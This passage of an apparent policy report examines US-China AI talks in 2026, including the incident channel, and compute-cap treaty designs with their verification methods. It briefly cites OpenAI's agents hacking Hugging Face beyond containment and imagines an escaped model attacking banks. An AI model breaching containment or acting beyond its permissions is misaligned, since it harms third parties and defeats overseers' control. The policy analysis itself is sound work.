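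The AI Futures Project suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although its own plan for 2040 puts international coordination first. Domestic regulation has the clear advantage that American regulators can send evaluators into American companies without asking Beijing. A federal speed limit could then stop Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI from pushing one another to go faster, and on these figures it could gain between about four months and a little over a year. The companies have shown that they will accept scrutiny without such a law, but not yet that they will slow down much.

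## The talks between Trump and Xi on AI

American companies cannot slow down for longer than their lead lasts unless Chinese companies slow down too, and only the two governments can arrange a joint slowdown. American and Chinese officials have held talks on AI since May 2024, and Trump and Xi discussed it in 2026. They have agreed to keep talking, to warn each other about serious incidents and, by one American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government has reported discussing slowing AI development.

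### From Geneva to Beijing

The first official US-China meeting on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to hold one. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. Each side published its own account, and the two governments did not hold a second meeting before Biden left office.

The agreement on nuclear weapons came that November, when Biden and Xi met in Lima. The United States, Britain and France had declared in 2022 that humans would keep control of their nuclear decisions, and in May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to do the same. Xi joined Biden in affirming the principle, and both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting. In this small example of matched steps, each side probably gave up little, since no nuclear power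 is known to have wanted a machine to make nuclear decisions.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president in nearly nine years. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed there to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

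Those talks began in September as part of a trade negotiation. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the two sides held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of economic consultations, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, used that round to press for an incident channel. Diplomats and security officials had conducted the Geneva talks. Trade negotiators meet more often and have more to bargain with, including chips, but a quarrel over tariffs could now also stop the AI talks.

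### Two accounts of the September agreement

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last evening, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the next day Beijing published its own list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reproduces the American passage on AI, which is almost the same as the Chinese one. The table compares the two passages.

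| Point | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI), which both leaders agreed to use | AI, with no mention of a new name |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
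| Incidents | They agreed to establish a communication channel | The same |

Both documents also cover a $30 billion tariff reduction in each direction, Iran's nuclear programme, tolls on international waterways and two pandas. Only the American one includes a Chinese promise to buy at least 10 million tonnes of coal (ChinaTechNews, *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). The Chinese list ends with a promise by the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum may matter more in an emergency than the AI channel, because China has cut off military contacts before. It suspended several military dialogues in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after an American fighter shot down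 a Chinese balloon.

The disagreement about the name is trivial in itself, but the White House announced that Xi had agreed to something that the Chinese government left out of its own account. The same thing happened two months later on a more serious subject.

Whether the two governments kept their promise depends partly on whether the dialogue was due "by" or "in" November. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to another department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but nothing to announce, as IANS reported in *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). On 24 November a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026)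 still described the dialogue as due that month. By early December neither government had announced that the dialogue had met. The White House could argue that the technical conversations or the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen met its deadline, but a separate session of the dialogue seems not to have happened, or to have happened quietly.

### What the incident channel is for

The incident channel is supposed to let either government warn the other quickly when something goes badly wrong with one of its AI models. Bessent described it in a speech on 10 November (summarised in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). He said the wider dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding, and that he expected the two sides to share their best methods of testing advanced models before release.

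The governments have not said which incidents count. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted this on the day after the state visit, and it was still true in mid-November. The fullest list of open questions comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told it that time had been very short and that the two sides had left the specifics for November. According to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, they still had to settle:

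- what makes a risk "major", and which behaviour by a model amounts to a serious loss of control
- which incidents a government must report, and how soon
- what information it must share
- what happens if it fails to report one

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

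The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents illustrates the difficulty. It seems to count as a serious incident, but OpenAI knew about it before the American government did, so the government could have warned Beijing promptly only if it had required OpenAI to report at once. A warning would also have revealed to Beijing what OpenAI's agents could do and where the company's containment was weak. Because the damage was confined to one platform, Washington would have had little reason to volunteer this information.

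If an American model escaped and began attacking Chinese banks, however, Washington would have a strong reason to explain quickly, because Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. The channel is therefore most likely to work for accidents that one country could mistake for an act of war, and least likely to work for those contained within a laboratory, although those might teach the other side's developers the most.

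If someone in a third country alters a Chinese open-weight model and uses it for an attack, it is also unclear whether Beijing should report this as an incident involving one of its models, or whether Beijing would even know.

### The hotline of 1963

Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was never a telephone. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between the two capitals took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev had his final offer read out on Radio Moscow to save time. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct link, which opened on 30 August. It used teleprinters because written messages gave each side time to translate and think, and left less room for misunderstanding than a conversation.

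The American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Johnson and Kosygin exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, which Israel said was a mistake. Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier to help, and used the hotline to tell Kosygin why they were flying towards the fighting. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war.

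The hotline between Washington and Moscow could not change what either side wanted. In December 1979, President Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but Soviet troops stayed for nine years.

The AI channel is meant for accidents, whereas the hotline carried whatever the leaders wanted to send. A closer precedent is an agreement that Washington and Moscow signed in September 1971. It required each of them to notify the other at once of an accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. It also covered signs of interference with warning systems. After setting up the hotline, the two governments took eight years to agree on what they must report over it, and a nuclear explosion is much easier to define than a serious loss of control over software. In 1987 they added permanent centres with their own staff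 to handle routine notifications. The United States and China have so far agreed to set up a channel, which is roughly the stage Washington and Moscow had reached in June 1963.

Speed may be a bigger problem now than it was then. A teleprinter was fast enough for a crisis that lasted days. An AI system copying itself across networks might do most of its damage in hours, before officials had decided whether the incident was serious enough to report.

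### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), attributes one sentence on AI to Xi, who said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. The two leaders did not settle their disputes over chips, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

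The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also reached an understanding on military AI. Neither government had put this in a written statement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in three ways with different meanings. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

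Which wording applies decides what would break the understanding:

- Both navies have guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a human would be too slow. This would break the first version if such a gun's software counts as AI, but not the third.
- A drone that loses its radio link and picks its own target would also break the first version. It would break the second only if one drone strike counts as a major action.
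- An officer who approves hundreds of targets from a computer's list, at a few seconds each, is "involved" under all three versions, even if the officer never rejects one.
- A system that launched a large missile attack by itself after detecting an enemy launch would break all of them.

Only the last case is a clear violation, and both governments had reason to avoid it anyway. A Pentagon directive from 2012 already required American weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

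Neither country could check the other's compliance from outside. A missile fired by an officer looks the same on radar as one fired by a computer, and a country that broke the understanding could later add a human signature to its records. The Biological Weapons Convention was similarly hard to verify, and the Soviet Union broke it for years without anyone being able to prove it. Unlike the convention, the understanding is unwritten and known only from one side's television interview, so China could deny that it ever agreed.

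The understanding would still be worth having if both leaders meant it. It would extend the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to ordinary warfare, and officers in both countries could cite it when someone proposed removing humans from a decision. Writing it down would be an easy next step, and a refusal by either side would be informative.

### None of it slows development

The results so far all belong to the weaker forms of restraint.

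| Meeting | Result | Form of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials explained their concerns | Talks |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Ban on a use |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to hold new talks on AI safety | Talks |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Talks and a hotline |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | Ban on a use, unwritten |

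A developer in either country could comply with all of this and still train its next model as soon as it could. Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

The exchange of test methods that Bessent expects could lead to shared safety standards, the next form of restraint. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, suggests that the two governments should now discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A strict requirement could slow development, but Trump would have to agree to it. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

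### Whether small agreements lead to larger ones

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking before an emergency forces them to. Officials who know each other can tell a genuine warning from a bluff more easily, and a government that has kept small promises is easier to trust with a large one. The former American officials in Chow's article make the more self-interested argument that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing can learn about American ones in the same way.

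The Cold War gives little support to the argument that small agreements build a habit that leads to larger ones. The two superpowers signed the test ban less than seven weeks after agreeing on the hotline, but the hotline was not yet working, so it cannot have built much of a habit. The fright that the Cuban missile crisis gave both leaders better explains both agreements. The 1971 agreement on accidents fits the argument even less well, because it came out of the SALT negotiations, which were already an attempt at a larger agreement.

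The opposite worry is that small agreements replace larger ones. The test ban gives this some support. Once fallout declined, the pressure for a complete ban faded. Governments agreed on the text of one only in 1996, and it has still not come into force. In September 2026 the White House announced the incident channel two weeks after the heads of the leading American companies had called for a slower pace. Trump could point to it as evidence that he was dealing with the danger, and within days he rejected working with China on AI safety.

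This risk is limited for now because neither government has proposed a cap that the smaller agreements could displace. It would grow if one did. The channel could also make a larger agreement more likely in a way the 1963 hotline could not, by showing Chinese developers the dangers that, as Eric Xu of Huawei suggested, only American developers may see so far. Yuyuan Tantian argues that without incident reports nobody can collect cases or learn how the risks develop. The channel could supply shared evidence if it carried detailed reports of what had gone wrong, but it would add little if it carried only emergency warnings. Which of these it carries would depend largely on how the questions left for November are settled.

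Regular contact also matters, and the record is mixed. The Geneva meeting led to nothing for two years, but AI has come up at all three of the presidents' meetings in 2026. A fourth is due in mid-December at the Miami summit of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. Rubio expected AI to feature there, but the presidents also have a tariff truce to settle. Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that the United States had stripped down the summit's agenda.

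### Britain's proposed compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to bring in more countries. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

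The channel between the United States and China is meant to let the two countries tell each other about incidents, and the outline would extend such disclosure to more countries. Its independent checks would go further than anything the two governments have announced, since neither has offered to let outsiders verify its reports. The outline would not limit the pace of development, although the danger Burnham described is self-improving AI.

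China may accept the idea more readily than the United States. Yuyuan Tantian wants more countries to have a say in AI governance, though Beijing would probably prefer to do this through the organisation it founded in July. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation that might control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). If he keeps to that position, the compact could still bind Google DeepMind's laboratories in London through British law, but it would not cover OpenAI's or Anthropic's work in California.

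## A treaty limiting computing power and how it could be checked

Nothing that Washington and Beijing have agreed so far limits how fast anyone develops AI, but a treaty capping compute would. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that compute is the natural thing to cap because inspectors can count chips and a few companies own most of them, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Two groups of researchers have designed agreements in enough detail to show what the governments would be signing. Inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately, but the tools for checking what the chips are used for are not ready, and a fixed cap would lose its effect within a few years.

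### Two designs

The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. It is a recommendation in the form of a story, called Plan A. In the story, the US and Chinese governments make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, companies would have built it in 2030.

Under the plan outlined in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure, and everyone pauses new training runs. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the project, the governments also take joint control of the supply of new chips. They trace existing chips through the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, then move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side can audit. Companies then resume training there under a ceiling on capability, which both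 countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising it at about the level of the most brilliant people and use models at that level to work on safety.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, proposes something closer to a halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the premise that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

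An Nvidia H100 chip does at most about 10^15 operations a second. If it runs at half that speed in practice, a thousand H100s would reach the upper limit in just over three weeks. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the limit to train and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about five times, so the treaty would bar both companies from training those models again.

The draft also bans keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the same speed, these chips would take four years to reach the upper limit but only two weeks to reach the lower one, so inspectors would miss some runs that needed approval.

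| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | A ceiling on capability that both countries raise together | No training run above 10^24 operations |
| What stays free | Commercial use of permitted models | Use of existing models, small training runs and clusters of up to 16 H100s |
| Who checks | Auditors from the rival country, in data centres and chip factories | Inspectors with continuing access to chips, and each country's intelligence services |
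| Who decides | Each government regulates its own companies | An Executive Council, initially the United States and China |
| Penalty | Destruction of computers built since the deal | Legal bans on forbidden research, and sanctions on countries that stay out |
| Duration | Until about 2040 | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades |

Plan A's penalty is the most unusual provision in either design. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes two ways to carry it out. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres. Or each could build its new data centres where the other could destroy them without starting a world war. For example, American ones could be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

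MIRI's limit is easier to measure because it is a number of operations, but a model's capabilities also depend on its training methods. A ceiling on capability addresses the danger directly, but both governments have to trust the tests used to judge whether a model has reached it. The United States would give up more than China under either design. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up the American technological lead, and Plan A lets dozens of companies around the world catch up. *Introducing Plan A* predicts that China will agree partly because it would prefer a guaranteed tie to losing.

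### Counting chips and checking their work

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides checking a compute limit into two tasks. Inspectors must first find the chips, then establish that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run.

| Method | What it can detect | What the rival learns | Ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Chips missing from a declared stock | How much compute each site has | Yes, with inspectors on site |
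| Power, heat and satellite images | Large undeclared data centres | Little that its satellites do not already show | Yes, for large sites |
| Site inspections | Undeclared equipment and removed chips | The site's layout and security | Yes, if governments grant access |
| Checking workloads | Training above the limit | Possibly details of models and customers | Mostly not |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects of any kind | Whatever the person knows | Partly, since protection is difficult |

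The chip count would begin at the factories, because only a few in the world can make advanced AI chips. Inspectors would compare the number of chips made with the number they found in data centres, and cameras would show whether anyone removed chips between visits. Future chips could report their rough location by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within a 10-millisecond round trip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. The rival would learn much less from these location checks than from a visit, but the chips would first need better protection against tampering.

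Power use reveals the largest sites. A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws at least 70 megawatts, as much as a small city, and must release the same amount of heat. Scher and Thiergart still consider tracking chips more reliable than searching for buildings, because smaller sites are harder to find and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several of them.

Checking what the chips were used for is much harder. One approach resembles financial accounting. A site declares every job, and inspectors confirm enough of them to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95 percent, the remaining 360,000 would be enough for 6.5 × 10^23 operations, about two-thirds of MIRI's upper limit. A site with 100,000 chips could exceed the limit in five days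 using the 5 percent left unaccounted for, so the accounts have to be nearly complete.

To confirm a declared job, inspectors could run part of it again and compare the results. This requires a computer that both countries trust not to leak their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose placing devices on the cables into a data centre to compute a fingerprint of all the data passing through. A fingerprint is a short code that identifies the data without disclosing it. An auditor could later ask for a piece of the original data and check that it matched the fingerprint.

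*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* adds that auditors could examine random samples of these records in rooms with no outside connection. If one record in 100 came from a forbidden job that an auditor would recognise, checking 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The rival would see very little of the site's work.

A simpler safeguard is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while a model answering questions sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. Such a group could serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. Another option is a tamper-resistant processor beside each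 chip that confirms what the chip is doing. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test a version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Plan A also needs a way to check capability tests. Its auditors would have to know that the model they tested was the one in use. Secure areas on some Nvidia chips can run code that both sides have approved without revealing either side's data to the other, but they may not withstand an attack by a government. Better hardware would not help if the tests missed a dangerous ability.

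Whistleblowers can reveal what no instrument would. A defector exposed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme after foreign governments had failed to establish it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work well for many kinds of agreement. An engineer would need a safe way to reach inspectors and, in some cases, a country willing to offer asylum. China and the United States would each have to accept that their citizens could report to a body that includes members from the other country.

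### What the governments could sign today

*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David [in Somerville], 2026) concludes that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen. More than a billion people use AI, so a shutdown would be enormously disruptive, and neither government is likely to accept one except in an emergency.

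*Introducing Plan A* estimates that the tools for checking a treaty are one to two years away. The interview summary puts the initial hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars, adding 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Cankaya is more cautious in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, writing that engineers still have to work out how to tap the fastest links inside a data centre and how to make enough of the devices, and that nobody has yet run the pilots that would build confidence.

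Cankaya wants the pilots to begin with inference, which means running a finished model rather than training a new one. Plan A also starts with inference. Confirming that chips run only permitted models is simpler than confirming that a training run stayed within its limit. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against verifying inference alone, because checks on training would let some training continue. MIRI's middle band, for example, permits training up to 10^24 operations and would need such checks.

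Researchers in both countries are already working together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 12 Chinese and Western researchers, argues that verification could widen the scope for cooperation between the two governments. Washington and Beijing could pay for a joint pilot before they agree on any limit.

### Why a fixed cap weakens

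Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of a each year, then after t years a fixed cap permits capabilities that originally required a^t times the cap. The table applies this to MIRI's upper limit with a = 3.

| Years after signing | A fixed cap permits what once took | The cap that would hold capability steady |
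|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 81 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^22 |

Four years after the treaty was signed, developers could legally train a model that would have required 81 times the permitted computing power at signing. Scher and colleagues expect better methods to make permitted models more capable, possibly much more capable, and their proposal lets the parties change the limits. The two governments would have to agree on a sacrifice every year to lower the limit. They could avoid this by making each reduction automatic unless both voted against it.

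If the cap keeps falling, clusters small enough to be exempt from inspection could soon reach it. After four years of reductions, an exempt cluster of 16 H100s could reach the cap in 18 days, compared with four years at the start. To keep that time at four years, negotiators would have to lower the exemption to a fifth of one H100, which would bring ordinary office and home computers under inspection.

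This is why MIRI's draft also restricts research. If restrictions cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.5, a fixed cap would permit only five times as much after four years, and the exemption would need to shrink to about three chips. The compute cap would also slow research, since researchers need large experiments to find some of the better methods. But ideas are far harder to inspect than chips. A government enforcing the ban would have to judge which papers and conversations were dangerous, and a mathematician working on something else might find a forbidden improvement by accident.

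Plan A would instead make all AI research public. No company could then keep its methods secret, and both governments would learn of improvements in time to adjust the rules. The drawback is that anyone running a secret project would also have access to the research.

### An agreement with a clock

Even if both countries stop training, they may go on buying chips. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how this affects an agreement. A leader and a follower both pause, but either could secretly resume. The follower starts six months behind. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from copying the leader and the rest from its own research. If only the leader stopped, the follower would catch up in 12 months rather than six, because there is less to copy as the gap closes.

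In the model, compute doubles every six months and research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that cheats late in the pause therefore catches up faster than one that cheats early, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

If one country cheats, the other has limited time to discover it and respond. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 points to each country, before subtracting anything for monitoring. Successful cheating is worth 3.2 points, and a race is worth 1.0. A country that is caught cheating ends up in a race, so if the chance of being caught in time is d, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2d on average. That falls to 2.5, the value of keeping the agreement, when d reaches 32 percent. With less time, a country needs more monitoring to have the same chance of catching the other. Each country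 will give up at most 1.5 points for monitoring, because that is what it gains by avoiding a race.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worth its cost at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. Several changes move that date:

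- If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, near the end of the planned 36-month pause. If it costs twice as much, no agreement is possible.
- If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after discovering a violation, the date moves forward to month 10.9.
- If the follower also commits to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Cooperation is then safer and so worth more.
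- If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and the agreement never begins at the original monitoring cost.

The last case matters because China is stronger than the follower in Gan's main example. That follower's own research matches what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce, while Epoch AI estimates that China has about 14 percent as much compute as the United States. In Gan's results, followers on either side of 14 percent end the agreement at month 8.0 and month 2.5, whereas Plan A's pause would last about five years.

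None of these dates is a forecast. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the burden assigned to monitoring is just as arbitrary. It also leaves out the secrets inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a government might want a much higher chance before trusting a rival with its survival. Under Gan's formula, a 90 percent chance of detection within the first 12 months would impose a burden of 5.2 points, over three times the 1.5 points each country would be willing to accept.

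The argument that time runs out because compute grows during the pause is more convincing than the dates. A treaty that also limited chip production would slow that growth and allow more time. China would object because its plans to spread AI through the economy depend on having more chips, and American chip companies would object too.

Waiting to sign has a similar effect. Epoch AI finds that sales of AI chips have doubled every nine months. If the world's stock grows at the same rate, it will be 16 times as large in three years. A country that then hid 1.5 percent of the total would have as much compute as 24 percent of today's stock. If methods also improved threefold each year, the hidden chips could do work that would now take more than six times today's stock. Inspectors would also have many more sites to visit. Scher and colleagues add that chip production may spread to more companies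 and countries, which would remove the narrow supply chain that makes counting possible.

### How long safety research would need

A treaty has to last long enough for researchers to make the next models safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines two promises a government might make on its own. One is to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe near 1 percent, and the other is to delay AI by no more than the 12 months a rival would need to catch up. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that going from automated programming to AI that outperforms the best experts would take 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 percent chance of humans losing control.

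The final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it nearly six times. That would take at least 17.2 months if the developer used all its compute for safety. The developer has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12-month delay, and can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes. Doing the safety work first and then developing as usual would cut the risk from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers would lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is. At half the assumed rate, the work would take more than 34 months, and a country could wait that long only if its rival waited too.

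A joint pause also does better in Gan's other model. When both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. A 12-month pause by both cuts it to 27 percent, and a 24-month pause cuts it to 7 percent. If only the leader observes a monthly risk ceiling, however, the chance rises to 97 percent, because the leader slows down late and the follower catches up when AI is most dangerous. The benefit of a joint pause depends on the assumption that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. Without it, even a 24-month pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe.

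### Hidden chips and copied models

Inspectors can confirm how known chips were used, but they cannot visit every place where unknown chips might be. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists having to prove a negative in this way among the main difficulties. The AI Futures Project expects 98.5 percent of existing chips to be traced, and calculates that a secret project using the rest would need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In one branch of its scenario, such a project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, compared with 200 million worldwide.

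That comparison is reassuring if the tracing works. Much less is known today, since nobody can say how many chips smugglers have already brought into China. A treaty would help by opening both countries' sales records and factories, but the 98.5 percent is a forecast of how well investigators would do with that access. Secret projects also gain from every year of better methods, so it makes sense to treat the decade as the most a treaty can provide.

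A treaty could not control models that people can already download. Both designs allow for this, since they aim only to stop new advances. Negotiators would still have to count further training of existing models towards the cap, or it would apply only to developers who started from scratch. Theft is a greater threat to Plan A because work on better models would continue under it. The plan's data centres would have connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices.

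### Other countries

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. According to Epoch AI's figures, about 18 percent of the world's AI compute is outside the two countries, so a purely bilateral treaty would provide a useful delay but would not last. Both designs therefore include ways to bring in other countries. Both offer access to AI to countries that join, and MIRI's draft also threatens sanctions against those that refuse.

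The chip supply gives Washington and Beijing a great deal of influence over other countries, but Taiwan would be a special problem. TSMC makes most of the chips that the treaty would need to track, and Beijing claims the island as its own territory. *Introducing Plan A* assumes that the two powers can tell the factories whom to supply and send auditors to check. But a Taiwanese government might see Chinese inspectors in its most important factories as a step towards annexation. Inspectors from a third country could count the chips instead, if China trusted them.

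### If the treaty collapses

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, after Russia suspended it in 2023. An AI treaty could end too, and if data centres had kept growing for years under it, both countries could switch all that compute to research at once. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, calls this stored-up compute "dry tinder", according to *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* says that a pause that failed to reduce the risk could leave the world worse off, with less political will and a faster race to come, though it says a simple slowdown is probably better than none.

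*Plan A* proposes destroying the new computers, which would remove the advantage of breaking the deal. But each country could then cripple the other's economy, and a false alarm or a stolen code could trigger the destruction. Limiting the number of chips from the start is safer because there would be less to destroy. *Plan A* mentions that option and says it would also be easier to enforce.

### The power of inspectors

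Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that two governments would need some trust in each other to keep a deal to limit computing power, even with monitoring. They would have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes, and each would have to believe that the other was not using inspections to spy. Friedman adds that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule but does not give the state a reason to keep accepting that rule as technology and leaders change.

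He is right that no system removes the need for trust, but a treaty does not need complete trust. In a stag hunt, each side needs only enough confidence that the other will hold back. Random sampling and limits on cables would provide some of that confidence while showing inspectors little. The reason to stay in the treaty would have to come from the danger of racing, and a government that stopped believing in that danger would probably leave, however good the monitoring was.

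Inspectors would also gain power over people at home. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement creates some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more. An agency that licenses every large computer and decides which research is legal could favour friendly companies or silence critics. Plan A reduces this risk by leaving each government to regulate its own companies and letting others see the results, so there is no world regulator to capture. This offers less protection in China, where the agency would answer to the Communist Party and citizens could not challenge it in independent courts. Rules limited to large clusters and training runs would leave most scientists and companies alone in both countries, but such narrow rules become harder to sustain as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

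## How the AI race compares with the space race

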